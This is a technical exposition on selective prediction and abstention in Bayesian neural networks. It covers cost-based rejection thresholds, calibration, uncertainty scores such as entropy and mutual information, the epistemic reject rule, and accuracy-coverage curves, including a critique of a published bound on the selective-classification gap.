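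In the example, the right-hand side is 400/104, or about 3.85. If a review cost more than that, one of the two answers would always be cheaper than a review.

Doctors make mistakes too. Singh, Srikantha and Lakhanpal (2026), in *Cost-Sensitive Conformal Prediction and Human-in-the-Loop Abstention*, add the expected cost of the reviewer's errors to the price of the review. If the reviewer gets 2% of cases wrong, a review costs

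1 + 0.02 × (100q + 4(1 − q))

This barely moves the lower threshold, from 0.01 to 0.011, but the upper one falls from 0.75 to 0.49. A scan with a 50% chance of cancer used to go to the doctor, but now it is better to raise the alarm at once, because the doctor might miss the cancer and a false alarm does little harm.

The costs can also be used earlier, when the network is trained. An approximate posterior leaves some things out, and the usual training methods ignore the costs in determining which. Cobb, Roberts and Gal (2018), in *Loss-Calibrated Approximate Inference in Bayesian Neural Networks*, added a term to the training objective that favours approximations leading to better decisions. With dropout, this amounts to adding a penalty that depends on the costs to the ordinary objective. Vadera, Ghosh and colleagues (2021), in *Post-hoc loss-calibration for Bayesian neural networks*, object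 that the user must then recompute the posterior whenever a cost changes. They also find it unappealing in principle to revise beliefs about the weights without new data, just because the costs have changed. An exact posterior would not need this adjustment, since the same probabilities could be used with any set of costs.

### What miscalibration costs

A cost-based threshold relies on the predicted probabilities being accurate. If every error again costs 20 and a review costs 1, the rule accepts inputs with a score of 0.95 because their expected error cost, 0.05 × 20 = 1, does not exceed the cost of a review. But if the network is overconfident and only 85% of these predictions are correct, the actual average cost is 0.15 × 20 = 3 per input, three times the cost of a review.

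Perez-Lebel, Varoquaux and colleagues (2025), in *Decision from Suboptimal Classifiers*, derive a formula for this kind of loss in any decision between two options. Let c(p) be the calibration curve, which gives the actual frequency of being right among inputs with score p. Applied to answering or abstaining, their result is that miscalibration costs

C_e × |c(p) − τ|

per input if p and c(p) lie on opposite sides of the threshold, and nothing otherwise. In the example this is 20 × |0.85 − 0.95| = 2, the difference between 3 and 1. If inputs scored 0.99 are right 96% of the time, the network is overconfident about them too, but it loses nothing, because answering is still the right decision.

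Underconfidence does less damage at these costs. If inputs scored 0.90 are right 97% of the time, the network sends them for review at a cost of 1 when answering would cost 0.6 on average, so it loses 0.4 on each. A needless review loses at most 1, the cost of the review, whereas answering an input that should have been reviewed can lose up to 19.

Recalibration removes this loss by replacing each score p with c(p) and keeping the threshold at 0.95. Perez-Lebel and colleagues prove that no rule based on the score alone has a lower expected cost. If the calibration curve never falls as the score rises, the user can instead keep the original scores and move the threshold to the score at which the curve reaches 0.95. Both methods require an estimate of the curve from held-out data. Recalibration that preserves the ranking of the inputs does not change the accuracy at each coverage, but it moves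 the network to the coverage that suits the costs.

Some loss remains even with perfect calibration. Suppose that an error costs 20 and a review costs 1, and that inputs scored 0.95 are right 95% of the time, but half of them are right 99% of the time and the other half 91%. Answering them all costs an average of 1 per input. With a score that separated the halves, the network could answer the first half at an average cost of 0.2 and send the second half for review at 1, which lowers the overall average to 0.6. Recalibration cannot achieve this saving because it gives inputs with the same score the same new score. Perez-Lebel and colleagues call the variation in accuracy among inputs with the same score the grouping loss.

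Hendrickx and colleagues call Chow's rule inappropriate for estimated probabilities and prefer thresholds fitted to the classifier's measured error rates. This differs less from recalibrating the probabilities than it seems to, since recalibration also uses measured error rates. A Bayesian neural network's probabilities need checking against measured error rates as much as any other network's. In the experiments with IVON, averaging over weight samples greatly improved calibration for one network and worsened it for another.

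Vadera and colleagues tested the rule on Bayesian networks, using an explicit penalty for each referral. They rotated CIFAR-10 photographs by up to 30 degrees to make them harder to classify, and drew 30 weight samples with a variant of Hamiltonian Monte Carlo that uses a small batch of data at each step. As they lowered the penalty, the networks referred more images and classified the rest more accurately, as expected under the rule.

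They then trained a second network to stay close to the Bayesian probabilities while favouring low-cost decisions. Its average cost was lower than that of the uncorrected probabilities at every referral cost they tried. This suggests that decisions based on the approximate posterior could have been better, though the second network also trained on ten newly rotated copies of each image, which may account for part of the gain. Its training used no labels, so it could not involve comparing confidence with actual accuracy, as recalibration does.

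### Stating a cost, an accuracy or a coverage

When errors and reviews can be measured in the same unit, it is natural to state the goal as a cost. A parcel company may know that a misrouted parcel costs £20 and that having a worker read an unclear label costs £1. A missed cancer and ten minutes of a radiologist's time are harder to compare, so a hospital may prefer to fix the selective accuracy and maximize coverage, or fix the coverage and maximize selective accuracy. *An optimum character recognition system using decision functions* (Chow, 1957) considered both a cost and a fixed rejection rate.

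*Optimal Strategies for Reject Option Classifiers* (Franc, Prusa and Voracek, 2023) proved that all three goals lead to the same kind of rule. The classifier picks the answer with the lowest expected cost and abstains if that cost exceeds a limit. The goal determines only the limit and what share of the inputs exactly at the limit to answer, chosen at random. A single threshold therefore still works when errors have unequal costs, with the expected cost of the best answer as the score.

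A target accuracy suits a contract or a regulation that caps the error rate. The target applies to the average over all answered inputs, so a network with a 95% target can answer some inputs with confidence below 0.95. If the confidences in the ten-input table were calibrated, the first four answers would have an expected accuracy of 96%, and the network could answer all four. The fourth has a confidence of only 0.92, but the other three raise the average above the target. If an error costs 20 and a review costs 1, Chow's rule sets a threshold of 0.95 for each input and would send the fourth for review.

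A target coverage works well when the number of reviewers is fixed. If a clinic receives 1,000 scans a day and its doctors can review 200, the network should refer the 200 with the lowest confidence. This method uses only the ranking of the scans by confidence, and the clinic can set the threshold from past scans without knowing their true labels. A cost-based threshold requires confidence scores that are accurate near the threshold.

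Fixing the coverage still implies an abstention cost. *Binary Classification with Bounded Abstention Rate* (2019) notes that the best rule under a limit on abstentions is also the best rule for some fixed abstention cost, which the user cannot know beforehand. The clinic can calculate this cost afterwards if its scores are calibrated. Suppose that the 200 referrals include every scan with a confidence below 0.88. The least confident scan that the network still answers has a 12% chance of an error, so the clinic is acting as if a review cost 12% as much as an error. If an error really costs as much as 20 reviews, answering that scan has an expected cost of 2.4 reviews, while referring it costs 1, so the clinic would gain from more reviewers until the threshold reached 0.95. If the threshold were already 0.98, the doctors would be reviewing some scans that the network could answer at a lower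 expected cost.

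## Which uncertainty score to threshold

If the posterior is right and all errors are equally bad, no score does better than the largest predictive probability. But in practice the posterior is an approximation, and some users care less about avoiding errors than about finding inputs for which the network has too little training data. Researchers have therefore proposed other scores, which all use the same weight samples and differ mainly in how they treat disagreement among the samples.

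### Five scores from one set of samples

Let p_s(k) be the probability that weight sample s gives to class k, and let p̂(k) be the average of these probabilities over all S samples. The network answers with the class that has the highest average, written κ. The simplest score is the average probability of that class:

largest probability = p̂(κ) = max_k p̂(k)

Predictive entropy takes the probabilities of all the classes into account:

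H(p̂) = −Σ_k p̂(k) log p̂(k)

Predictive entropy is zero when one class has all the probability, and it reaches its maximum, log K, when all K classes are equally probable. With natural logarithms, it is measured in nats.

The mutual information between the label and the weights subtracts the average entropy of the individual samples:

I = H(p̂) − (1/S) Σ_s H(p_s)

If every sample gives the same probabilities, the two terms are equal and I is zero, and it grows as the probabilities differ more between samples. In many texts, H(p̂) is interpreted as the total uncertainty, the average entropy of the samples as the aleatoric part, and I as the epistemic part.

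The standard deviation of the winning class measures disagreement about the answer alone:

σ(κ) = √( Σ_s (p_s(κ) − p̂(κ))² / (S − 1) )

Wieczorek, Daun and colleagues (2025), in *Variational Visual Question Answering for Uncertainty-Aware Selective Prediction*, subtract it from the average probability to get what they call a risk-averse selector:

risk-averse score = p̂(κ) − σ(κ)

Entropy, mutual information and the standard deviation rise with uncertainty, so their signs must be reversed before they can serve as confidence scores.

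Two hypothetical scans, each classified into one of two classes using ten weight samples, show how the scores differ. For the unanimous scan, every sample gives "cancer" a probability of 0.7. For the split scan, seven samples give it a probability of 1 and three give it 0.

| Score | Unanimous scan | Split scan |
|---|---|---|
| Largest probability | 0.70 | 0.70 |
| Predictive entropy (nats) | 0.611 | 0.611 |
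| Mutual information (nats) | 0 | 0.611 |
| Standard deviation of the winning class | 0 | 0.48 |
| Mean minus standard deviation | 0.70 | 0.22 |

The largest probability and the entropy depend only on the average prediction, so they are the same for both scans. Mutual information is zero for the unanimous scan, where each sample is as uncertain as the average. For the split scan, it equals the entropy of the average prediction, because each sample is certain.

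### Largest probability or entropy

With two classes, largest probability and entropy rank predictions by confidence in the same order. The probabilities are p and 1 − p, and the entropy falls steadily as the larger one rises from 0.5 to 1. Every threshold on one score therefore has an equivalent threshold on the other.

With three classes, the two scores can rank photographs differently. Suppose the average probabilities are (0.5, 0.5, 0) for one photograph and (0.55, 0.225, 0.225) for another. The largest probability is higher for the second photograph, 0.55 against 0.5. But the second photograph also has higher entropy, 1.000 nats against 0.693, which makes it the less certain by that score. The first photograph has lower entropy because one class is ruled out completely, but that doesn't help choose between the other two. If the probabilities are right, the network has a 50% chance of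 being wrong on the first photograph and a 45% chance on the second.

Entropy is the better choice when the user judges the probabilities themselves by the log loss, the negative logarithm of the probability given to the true class. The expected log loss of a prediction is its entropy, so the first photograph is then the one to answer. Hofman, Sale and Hüllermeier (2025), in *Uncertainty Quantification for Machine Learning*, generalise this to the rule that the score used for rejection should match the loss by which the user judges the answers. For counting errors, the matching score is the largest probability. Wieczorek and colleagues found that the largest probability consistently did better than entropy in their experiments with visual question answering.

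The score should also match the network that gives the answer. To save time, a system might answer with the mean network and use weight samples only to compute the score. Suppose the mean network answers "beagle", while the samples give "foxhound" an average probability of 0.85 and "beagle" 0.10. If the score is the highest average probability, 0.85, the system would accept "beagle" even though the samples give it only a 10% chance of being right. The system should instead threshold the average probability of the class it returns. Schweighofer, Aichberger and colleagues (2024), in *On Information-Theoretic Measures of Predictive Uncertainty*, compared nine entropy-based measures and likewise found that, on data like the training data, matching the measure to the predicting model worked best.

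### Why disagreement alone misses errors

Mutual information and the standard deviation measure only how much the weight samples disagree. If every weight sample gives two classes a probability of 0.5 each, both scores are zero, the most confident value possible, even though the predicted class is a guess between the two. Thresholding either score would therefore accept the blurred photograph from the dog website before almost any other.

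Experiments on ordinary test data support this reasoning. *Uncertainty Decomposition via Cyclical SG-MCMC and Soft-label Learning for Subjective NLP* (2026) compares total entropy with an epistemic score on language tasks that involve subjective judgement. The probability that a randomly chosen error had a higher uncertainty than a randomly chosen right answer was 0.698 for total entropy and 0.639 for the epistemic score, where 0.5 is chance. *Quantifying the Uncertainty of Foundation Models with Singular Value Ensembles* (2026) reports that the largest probability also beat mutual information on CIFAR-100. Errors on familiar kinds of image come from both aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty, and mutual information measures only the epistemic part.

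### Subtracting the standard deviation

The risk-averse score penalizes disagreement by subtracting the standard deviation from the average probability, without changing the predicted class. Suppose one answer has an average probability of 0.95 with a standard deviation of 0.02, and another has 0.96 with 0.08. The second ranks higher by average probability, but its risk-averse score is 0.88, compared with 0.93 for the first. With a threshold of 0.9 on the risk-averse score, the network would give the first answer and withhold the second.

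Wieczorek and colleagues interpret the score as a cautious lower bound. If the sampled probabilities of the winning class follow a normal distribution, about 84% of them lie above the mean minus one standard deviation. This interpretation can be badly wrong when the samples fall into separate groups. For the split scan, the score is 0.22, but only 70% of the samples lie above it, and the rest are at zero.

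With an exact posterior, there would be no reason to subtract a penalty, because the unanimous scan and the split scan would have the same 30% chance of an error. The penalty makes sense when the posterior is approximate, because its average may be too confident where the samples disagree. The size of the penalty has to be chosen empirically. The economic theory of risk aversion would suggest using the variance, but Wieczorek and colleagues chose the standard deviation because it worked better.

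The benefit also depends on how the samples are generated. The score helped under strict error limits for networks trained with IVON, but gave no systematic gain with Monte Carlo dropout. Wieczorek and colleagues speculate that this is because dropout training does not actively learn the posterior. The score is lower than the average probability whenever the samples disagree, so it is underconfident as a probability. A threshold derived from costs therefore does not apply to it.

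### Counting the samples that agree

Other rules count weight samples instead of averaging them. *An Efficient Confidence Measure-Based Evaluation Metric for Breast Cancer Screening* describes a rule with two parameters, a fraction N and a probability P. The network answers with class k if

(number of samples with p_s(k) ≥ P) / S ≥ N

The study draws 1,000 networks from the posterior. With N = 0.6 and P = 0.7, at least 600 of them must give the same class, benign or malignant, a probability of at least 0.7. Otherwise the image is left unclassified. If N is one half or less, both classes can meet these conditions, so the rule needs a way to choose between them.

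Raising P requires samples to be more confident, and raising N requires more of them to agree. With N = 0.6 and P = 0.9, the split scan passes because seven of its ten samples are certain, and the unanimous scan fails. With N = 0.9 and P = 0.6, the unanimous scan passes and the split scan fails.

The rule applies a threshold to a quantile. Requiring at least 60% of the samples to give a class 0.7 or more is the same as requiring the value that 60% of them reach or exceed to be at least 0.7. Setting N to 0.5 in effect applies the threshold to the median, the score used in the Melbourne parking study. If the samples follow a normal distribution, setting N to 0.84 gives roughly the risk-averse score.

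The breast-screening study recommends fixing P, for example at 0.5, and adjusting N, because N determines how much of the sampled distribution has to agree. Raising N also reduced the number of images answered more than raising P did. With P at 0.5, the network answered no images when N was 0.95, but with N at 0.5, it still answered three-quarters of the images when P was 0.95.

But with P fixed at 0.5, the rule depends only on each network's predicted class, not on the probability it assigns to that class. If all 1,000 networks gave an image a 51% chance of being malignant, it would pass even at N = 1. Mutual information has the same weakness, but a higher P would remove it from this rule.

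*A Bayesian Deep Learning Framework for End-To-End Prediction of Emotion from Heartbeat* (Harper and Southern, 2019) uses a similar rule for a network that predicts a number. The network uses the intervals between heartbeats to estimate how pleasant a person's emotional state is, and the midpoint of the rating scale separates "low" from "high". Harper and Southern run each recording through the network 1,001 times with Monte Carlo dropout and accept an answer if at least a share α of the outputs lies on one side of the midpoint. At α = 0.5, the answer is the side on which the median falls, and the network answers every input because the number of passes is odd.

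They argue that the distance between a prediction and the midpoint is not enough to judge confidence. On a scale from 1 to 9 with its midpoint at 5, normally distributed outputs with a mean of 5.5 and a standard deviation of 0.2 lie above the midpoint about 99% of the time, compared with only 77% for a mean of 6.5 and a standard deviation of 2. At α = 0.9, the network would accept the first prediction and reject the second, even though the second is further from the midpoint. In their data, too, no cut-off on the predicted value could have separated the accepted predictions from the rejected ones.

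The spread of the dropout outputs measures how much the sampled networks disagree about the prediction, but not the noise in people's own ratings. If all 1,001 outputs were 5.1, the rule would accept "high" at any α, even if a person with that recording were almost as likely to report a low rating.

Counting how many samples agree also produces ties. With ten samples, the share in agreement can take only a few values, and every input on which all ten agree gets the same score. No threshold can separate those inputs, which may be most of the test set if the network is accurate. Averaging the samples' probabilities rarely produces ties.

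### Abstaining when the expected regret is high

Franc and Paplham give disagreement a precise role by making regret the quantity to minimise. Regret is the network's expected loss minus that of the best possible predictor, which knows the true weights θ but still makes errors when the labels are noisy. It measures how much of the network's expected loss comes from not knowing the weights.

Let ŷ be the network's answer, h(x, θ) the best answer under weights θ, and ℓ the loss. The network cannot know its actual regret, so it averages over the posterior:

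E(x) = average over θ and y of [ ℓ(y, ŷ) − ℓ(y, h(x, θ)) ]

Under the epistemic reject rule, the model answers when E(x) is at most δ, the penalty for an abstention, and abstains otherwise. Franc and Paplham prove that this rule minimises the expected sum of regret and abstention penalties. The proof follows the same steps as the one for Chow's rule, with regret in place of loss.

The form of E(x) depends on the loss. If every error costs 1 and a right answer costs nothing (the 0/1 loss), it is

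E(x) = average over θ of [ max_k p(y = k | x, θ) ] − max_k p(y = k | x, D)

The expected regret is the average confidence of the individual weight samples minus the confidence of their averaged prediction. For the earlier photograph on which five samples disagreed between "beagle" and "foxhound", these were 0.89 and 0.63, a difference of 0.26. The expected regret is 0 for the unanimous scan and 0.3 for the split scan.

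With the log loss (cross-entropy), E(x) is the mutual information. With squared error, it is the variance of the predicted means across the weight samples. Researchers had used both measures for years on other grounds, and the theorem justifies both measures in terms of a decision.

The 0/1 form ignores any disagreement that does not affect the answer. Suppose half the samples give "beagle" a probability of 0.55 and the other half give it 0.99. Knowing which half was right would not change the answer, so the expected regret is zero. It would make the probability more accurate, so the mutual information is above zero, at 0.17 nats. Hofman and colleagues point out that zero 0/1 regret means only that the samples agree on the most likely class, and that the network may still be very unsure of the probabilities.

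Franc and Paplham tested the rule on synthetic data for which they could calculate everything exactly. In each of 3,000 trials, they drew the coefficients of a cubic polynomial from a normal prior and generated training points from the polynomial, with noise that increased from left to right. They then compared epistemic uncertainty, total uncertainty and the noise level alone as scores, calculating for each the average regret on the answered inputs over all levels of coverage.

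Epistemic uncertainty gave the lowest regret at every training set size. Total uncertainty did almost as well with few training points, because most of the uncertainty then came from lack of data. As the training set grew, noise came to make up most of the total, and total uncertainty performed more like the noise level alone. The experiment confirms the theorem in a case where the model and the prior are exactly right. It did not use a neural network, and Franc and Paplham leave real tasks, which need heavy approximation, to future work.

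The rule suits a user who wants to know where the training data fall short. For the unfamiliar animal on the dog website, on which the two halves of the posterior disagree, the expected regret is 0.99 − 0.5 = 0.49, so the network abstains unless the penalty for abstaining is very high. For the blurred photograph, the expected regret is zero, so the network answers. It will be wrong half the time, as would the best possible predictor. A doctor who wants few wrong diagnoses, whether or not the errors are avoidable, should threshold total uncertainty instead.

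Some users want to limit both kinds of loss. Paplhám, Waegeman and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Epistemic Uncertainty*, consider a network that must answer as many inputs as possible while keeping its average loss below one limit and its average regret below another. They prove that the best uncertainty score is a weighted sum,

(1 − λ) × aleatoric + λ × epistemic

with λ between 1/2 and 1. At λ = 1/2 the score is half the total uncertainty, which ranks inputs in the same order as the total. At λ = 1 it is the epistemic part alone. The weight on the epistemic part is never the smaller one, because both limits penalise regret but only one of them penalises noise.

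To measure regret on real images, Paplhám and colleagues used datasets in which several people had labelled each image, and treated the distribution of those labels as the truth. One of these datasets, CIFAR-10H, has about 50 labels for each of 10,000 photographs. They tested 14 methods of estimating uncertainty. On CIFAR-10H, the methods ranked in almost the same order for avoiding loss as for avoiding regret, with a correlation of 0.96, because the inputs with the highest expected loss were mostly those with the highest regret.

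The two rankings of the methods agreed less when the networks learned from the full distribution of human labels instead of one label per image. The networks' predictions then came closer to the truth, and noise made up a larger share of the remaining loss. On one set of tree photographs, the correlation between the rankings fell from 0.98 to 0.25.

An input with high regret is not necessarily the best one to label next. Paplhám and colleagues used the true regret to choose which images to label. On most of their datasets this did no better than choosing at random, or did worse, and standard scores such as entropy generally chose better. A label is useful if it improves predictions on many other inputs, but a strange image with high regret may not resemble any others.

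Hofman and colleagues found that mutual information performed best on a different task, detecting inputs of a kind absent from the training data. *Out-of-Distribution Detection from Small Training Sets using Bayesian Neural Network Classifiers* (2025) found that mutual information performed worst on CIFAR-10, and attributed this to the choice of prior. The best possible detector would compare how common an input is in the new data with how common it is in the training data. Neither quantity depends on the posterior over labels, so no disagreement score is certain to track this comparison.

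### The dispute over mutual information

In *Quantifying Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty in Machine Learning*, Wimmer, Sale and colleagues (2022) object to the entropy-based split. They list properties that a measure of epistemic uncertainty should have, such as being highest when the network has learned nothing, and show that mutual information lacks several of them.

Wimmer and colleagues' main example has two classes and an unknown probability q of the positive class. A network with no information about q might treat every value from 0 to 1 as equally plausible. Its total uncertainty is then 1.00 bit, the entropy of a fair coin toss, of which 0.72 is aleatoric and 0.28 is epistemic (the mutual information). A second network gives q = 0 and q = 1 equal probability and rules out every value in between. Its epistemic part is 1.00, the maximum, even though it has more information about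 q than the first. Wimmer and colleagues conclude that mutual information measures conflict among the plausible hypotheses more than it measures ignorance.

They also object to the aleatoric part. It is an average over the posterior, so it depends on what the network has learned and can be higher or lower than the true noise. They trained ensembles and Laplace approximations on two image benchmarks, using between 1% and 100% of the training data. The noise in the images stayed the same, but the aleatoric estimate fell as the training set grew in three of the four cases. In those cases, some of the uncertainty attributed to noise when the training set was small was due to a lack of data.

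Franc and Paplham reply that the required properties may not suit the task of deciding when to abstain. For a network evaluated by log loss, mutual information is the expected regret, and thresholding it is optimal whether or not it fits a general notion of ignorance. The example supports this. Knowing the true value of q would reduce the first network's expected loss from 1 bit to 0.72, a gain of 0.28. For the second network, it would make the label certain, a gain of the full 1 bit. These gains are the mutual information values that Wimmer and colleagues find too low and too high.

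The reply establishes what mutual information is useful for, but it does not answer the objection about the aleatoric part. The theorem assumes an exact posterior. If the posterior is wrong, the estimate of regret is also wrong. Uncertainty from missing knowledge can then appear as noise, and the network can answer when it should abstain.

Eyke Hüllermeier, one of the critics, has since written *Evaluating Epistemic Uncertainty* with Franc and Paplhám. They accept mutual information as an estimate of regret under the log loss, and ask researchers to say which decision an uncertainty score is meant to support. They also tested whether separate aleatoric and epistemic estimates help a user limit both loss and regret. On two image datasets where loss and regret clearly ranked inputs differently, the best weighted sum of a method's two estimates typically closed only 4% and 9% of the gap between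 its best single estimate and the optimum.

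## How accuracy changes as the prediction ratio falls

Once a score ranks the inputs, the threshold determines only how far down the ranking the network answers. Plotting selective accuracy against coverage for every threshold gives the accuracy-coverage curve. As coverage falls, the curve rises only where the network drops inputs on which its accuracy is below its current average.

### What a stricter threshold removes

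Multiplying coverage by selective accuracy cancels the number of answered inputs:

coverage × selective accuracy = (number of right answers given) / N

In the ten-input example, the network answers six inputs (coverage 0.6) and gets five right, so its selective accuracy is 5/6. Multiplying coverage by selective accuracy gives 0.5, the fraction of all inputs answered correctly. A stricter threshold never adds an answer, so this fraction can only fall or stay the same. Selective accuracy rises only if the stricter threshold removes a larger proportion of the wrong answers than of the right ones.

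Suppose a network has coverage c and selective accuracy A. A stricter threshold drops a fraction d of all inputs, and the network was right on a fraction b of those it drops. The new selective accuracy is

(cA − db) / (c − d) = A + d(A − b) / (c − d)

Dropping the least confident answers raises accuracy if those answers are right less often than the full set, and lowers it if they are right more often. The dropped answers may still be mostly right. Suppose a network is right on 90% of all inputs and drops the least confident tenth of its answers. If half of the dropped answers were right, accuracy rises to 94.4%. If 85% of them were right, it rises only to 90.6%, and the user loses 85 right answers for every 15 errors avoided.

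The same arithmetic recovers b from a published curve. If a network reaches 92% accuracy at coverage 0.9 and 95% at coverage 0.8, its correct predictions make up 0.828 and 0.76 of all inputs. The difference of 0.068 comes from the tenth of the inputs that it answers only at the higher coverage, so its accuracy on them is 68%. Someone deciding whether to send those inputs for review needs this figure more than either average. If an error costs as much as 20 reviews, Chow's rule requires at least 95% accuracy, so the inputs should go to review.

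### The curve of a calibrated score

If the confidence score is perfectly calibrated, accuracy on the answered inputs equals their average confidence. Raising the confidence threshold τ removes the lowest confidences from this average, so accuracy never falls as the prediction ratio falls. This also holds without perfect calibration, as long as inputs with higher scores are at least as likely to be predicted correctly as inputs with lower scores.

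For example, suppose the confidences are calibrated and spread evenly between 0.5 and 1. If the model predicts only when its confidence is at least τ, the prediction ratio is r = 2(1 − τ) and the accuracy on those predictions is (1 + τ)/2, which equals 1 − r/4. Accuracy is 75% when the model predicts on every input, 87.5% at a prediction ratio of 0.5 and 95% at 0.2.

These statements hold for the whole distribution of inputs. On a finite test set, even a calibrated score gives a curve with dips, especially at low coverage, where few answers remain. With 200 test images and a coverage of 0.1, only 20 answers remain, so one error changes the accuracy by five percentage points. The dips in the ten-input example could easily be due to chance. A broad dip over thousands of inputs more likely means that the network gives high confidence to wrong answers on some group of them.

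### The upper limit

Let a be the network's accuracy at full coverage. Out of N inputs it gets aN right, and no threshold can raise that number. The best conceivable score would place all of these inputs above all the errors. Selective accuracy would be 100% until coverage reached a. After that the network would have no right answers left to add, so the running total would stay at a:

upper limit(c) = 1 if c ≤ a, and a/c if c > a

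The ten-input network has a = 0.7, which gives the following curve and limit.

| Coverage | Right answers | Selective accuracy | Upper limit | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 to 0.4 | 1 to 4 | 100% | 100% | 0 |
| 0.5 | 4 | 80% | 100% | 20 points |
| 0.6 | 5 | 83% | 100% | 17 points |
| 0.7 | 6 | 86% | 100% | 14 points |
| 0.8 | 6 | 75% | 88% | 13 points |
| 0.9 | 7 | 78% | 78% | 0 |
| 1.0 | 7 | 70% | 70% | 0 |

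The network meets the limit at coverage 0.9 because it gets the one input it leaves out, number 10, wrong. Between coverages 0.5 and 0.8 it falls short of the limit because it ranks two inputs it gets wrong, numbers 5 and 8, above inputs it gets right.

A network reaches the limit at every coverage only if its score separates right answers from wrong ones perfectly, and noisy labels usually make that impossible. Suppose the evenly spread confidences from earlier are the true probabilities of being right, given everything in the input. Then no score computed from the input could give higher accuracy at any coverage. Even so, the accuracy at coverage 0.75 is 81%, while the limit is 100%. To reach the limit, the score would have to predict the noise in each label.

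### Five sources of the gap

Rabanser and Papernot call the distance between the limit and the actual curve the selective-classification gap, Δ(c), and trace it to five sources. In their formulas, which are for two classes, η(x) is the true probability that input x belongs to class 1, and η_h(x) is the true probability that the classifier's answer on x is right. The averages in the table are over the inputs that the network answers at coverage c.

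| Source | Term in the bound | What reduces it |
|---|---|---|
| Label noise (Bayes noise) | average of 1 − max(η, 1 − η) | nothing, for given inputs |
| Approximation error | average distance between η_h and η | a larger or pre-trained network |
| Ranking error | accuracy of the best possible selection at coverage c, minus accuracy of the actual selection | a score that reorders the inputs |
| Statistical noise | C√(log(1/δ)/n) | more test data |
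| Everything else | no single formula | better optimisation, finer scores, adaptation to new data |

The best possible selection contains the fraction c of inputs with the highest η_h. In the statistical term, n is the number of test inputs, C is a constant and δ is the probability that the bound fails. This term is the same at every coverage, although selective accuracy is noisier at low coverage because it depends on only c × n answers. The last row includes imperfect training, tied scores and differences between the training and test data, which widened the gap in the paper's own tests.

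According to the central theorem, the true gap is at most the sum of the label-noise, approximation and ranking terms. The gap measured on n test inputs may exceed this sum by the statistical term.

The following case contradicts the theorem as printed. Let class 1 have probability 0.4 for every input, and let the classifier always predict class 1. Its accuracy is 0.4 at every coverage. At coverage 0.4 the upper limit is 1, so the gap is 0.6. The label-noise term is 1 − 0.6 = 0.4. The approximation term is zero because η_h and η are both 0.4, and the ranking term is zero because every selection is equally accurate. The three terms add up to 0.4, which is less than the gap of 0.6.

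The longer proof in the appendix contains two mistaken steps. It starts by asserting that the inputs on which the classifier is certain to be right make up at least a fraction a of the total. An average accuracy of a does not imply this, and in the example there are no such inputs. The proof then correctly splits the gap into two parts:

Δ(c) = [upper limit(c) − accuracy of the best possible selection] + ranking error

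It replaces the part in brackets with the average of η_h minus an indicator that equals 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. That average is always zero because η_h is defined as the probability of a right answer. In the example, however, the part in brackets is 0.6.

The approximation term is also the wrong quantity. It compares the probability that the answer is right with the probability of class 1, when it should use the probability that the best answer is right. If class 1 has probability 0.1 and the classifier sensibly answers "class 0", the printed term is 0.8, although no classifier could do better. The term that repairs the bound is

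corrected approximation error = average of max(η, 1 − η) − η_h

In the example, the corrected term is 0.6 − 0.4 = 0.2, and the sum becomes 0.6, which equals the gap. The corrected bound also holds in general. The label-noise term and the corrected term add up to the average of 1 − η_h, which is the selective risk. The upper limit is never above 1, so the gap is never larger than the selective risk. The ranking term cannot be negative, so including it never takes the bound below the gap.

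This proof also shows how loose the bound is. At any coverage up to a, the gap equals the selective risk, so label noise and approximation error already account for all of it, and the ranking term counts part of it again. The five sources are a useful checklist, but their sizes are not separate shares of the gap. Rabanser and Papernot warn that the sources interact. For instance, a larger network often gives better answers and also ranks them better.

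Their experiments measure the gap directly, so they do not depend on the theorem. The larger model had the smaller gap in both comparisons. On CIFAR-100, the gap averaged over all coverages was 0.086 for a small convolutional network and 0.033 for ResNet-18, a larger standard network. On multiple-choice questions from the MMLU test, it was 0.107 for the language model Gemma 3 with 4 billion parameters and 0.082 for the version with 12 billion. The 4-billion-parameter model's average gap was 0.018 on the easiest quarter of the questions and 0.316 on the noisiest quarter. These comparisons reflect accuracy as well as ranking, because the average gap depends on the share of answers that are correct.

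### Rescaling and reordering

Recalibration leaves the curve unchanged if it preserves the order of the scores and creates no ties. Histogram binning, a common recalibration method, sorts the scores into a few intervals and gives every input in an interval the same new score. If the ten inputs go into two bins of five, the upper bin gets a score of 0.8 and the lower one 0.6. The network can answer five inputs at 80% accuracy or all ten at 70%, but it can no longer answer only the four highest-scoring inputs, all of which it gets right. Isotonic regression, which fits a rising step function, can also create ties.

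In his August 2025 thesis, Rabanser listed binning and vector scaling, which transforms the logits class by class, among the methods that often improve the ranking. But in their October paper, he and Papernot advise against using either for selective prediction, citing work by Le-Coz and colleagues in which both methods consistently made the ranking worse.

Temperature scaling is a more subtle case. With two classes and a temperature T, the confidence is 1/(1 + exp(−gap/T)), where the gap is the difference between the logits. A larger gap gives a higher confidence at every temperature, so the order never changes. With three or more classes it can. Rabanser and Papernot give an example with logits (−2, −3, −3) for one input and (0, −0.1, −3) for another:

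| Temperature | Confidence, logits (−2, −3, −3) | Confidence, logits (0, −0.1, −3) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.576 | 0.512 |
| 3 | 0.411 | 0.428 |

At temperature 1, the second input has the lower confidence because one other class has a logit very close to the highest. A higher temperature shrinks the differences between logits, so the number of classes with logits fairly near the highest matters more than how close the nearest one is. The first input has two such classes, so its confidence drops below that of the second.

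Rabanser and Papernot argue that such swaps are rare because two inputs can tie only at isolated temperatures. This does not follow, since changing the temperature from 1 to 3 swaps every pair whose scores cross an odd number of times in between. Their measurements are better evidence that the effect is small. They compared four confidence scores on CIFAR-100 with three networks, repeating each experiment with five random seeds. The thesis gives the full results:

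| Network | Quantity | Plain softmax | Temperature scaling | Self-adaptive training | Ensemble of five |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small network | average gap | 0.086 | 0.085 | 0.081 | 0.065 |
| Small network | calibration error | 0.142 | 0.008 | 0.116 | 0.019 |
| ResNet-18 | average gap | 0.033 | 0.033 | 0.028 | 0.026 |
| ResNet-18 | calibration error | 0.052 | 0.045 | 0.034 | 0.026 |
| WideResNet-50 | average gap | 0.031 | 0.032 | 0.028 | 0.026 |
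| WideResNet-50 | calibration error | 0.066 | 0.050 | 0.046 | 0.030 |

Temperature scaling removed almost all of the small network's calibration error but changed its average gap by only 0.001. Self-adaptive training, which relabels uncertain examples during training, left that network badly calibrated but narrowed the gap slightly more. The ensemble had the smallest gap in all three cases. Ensembles are also usually more accurate at full coverage, so better ranking may not explain all of the reduction.

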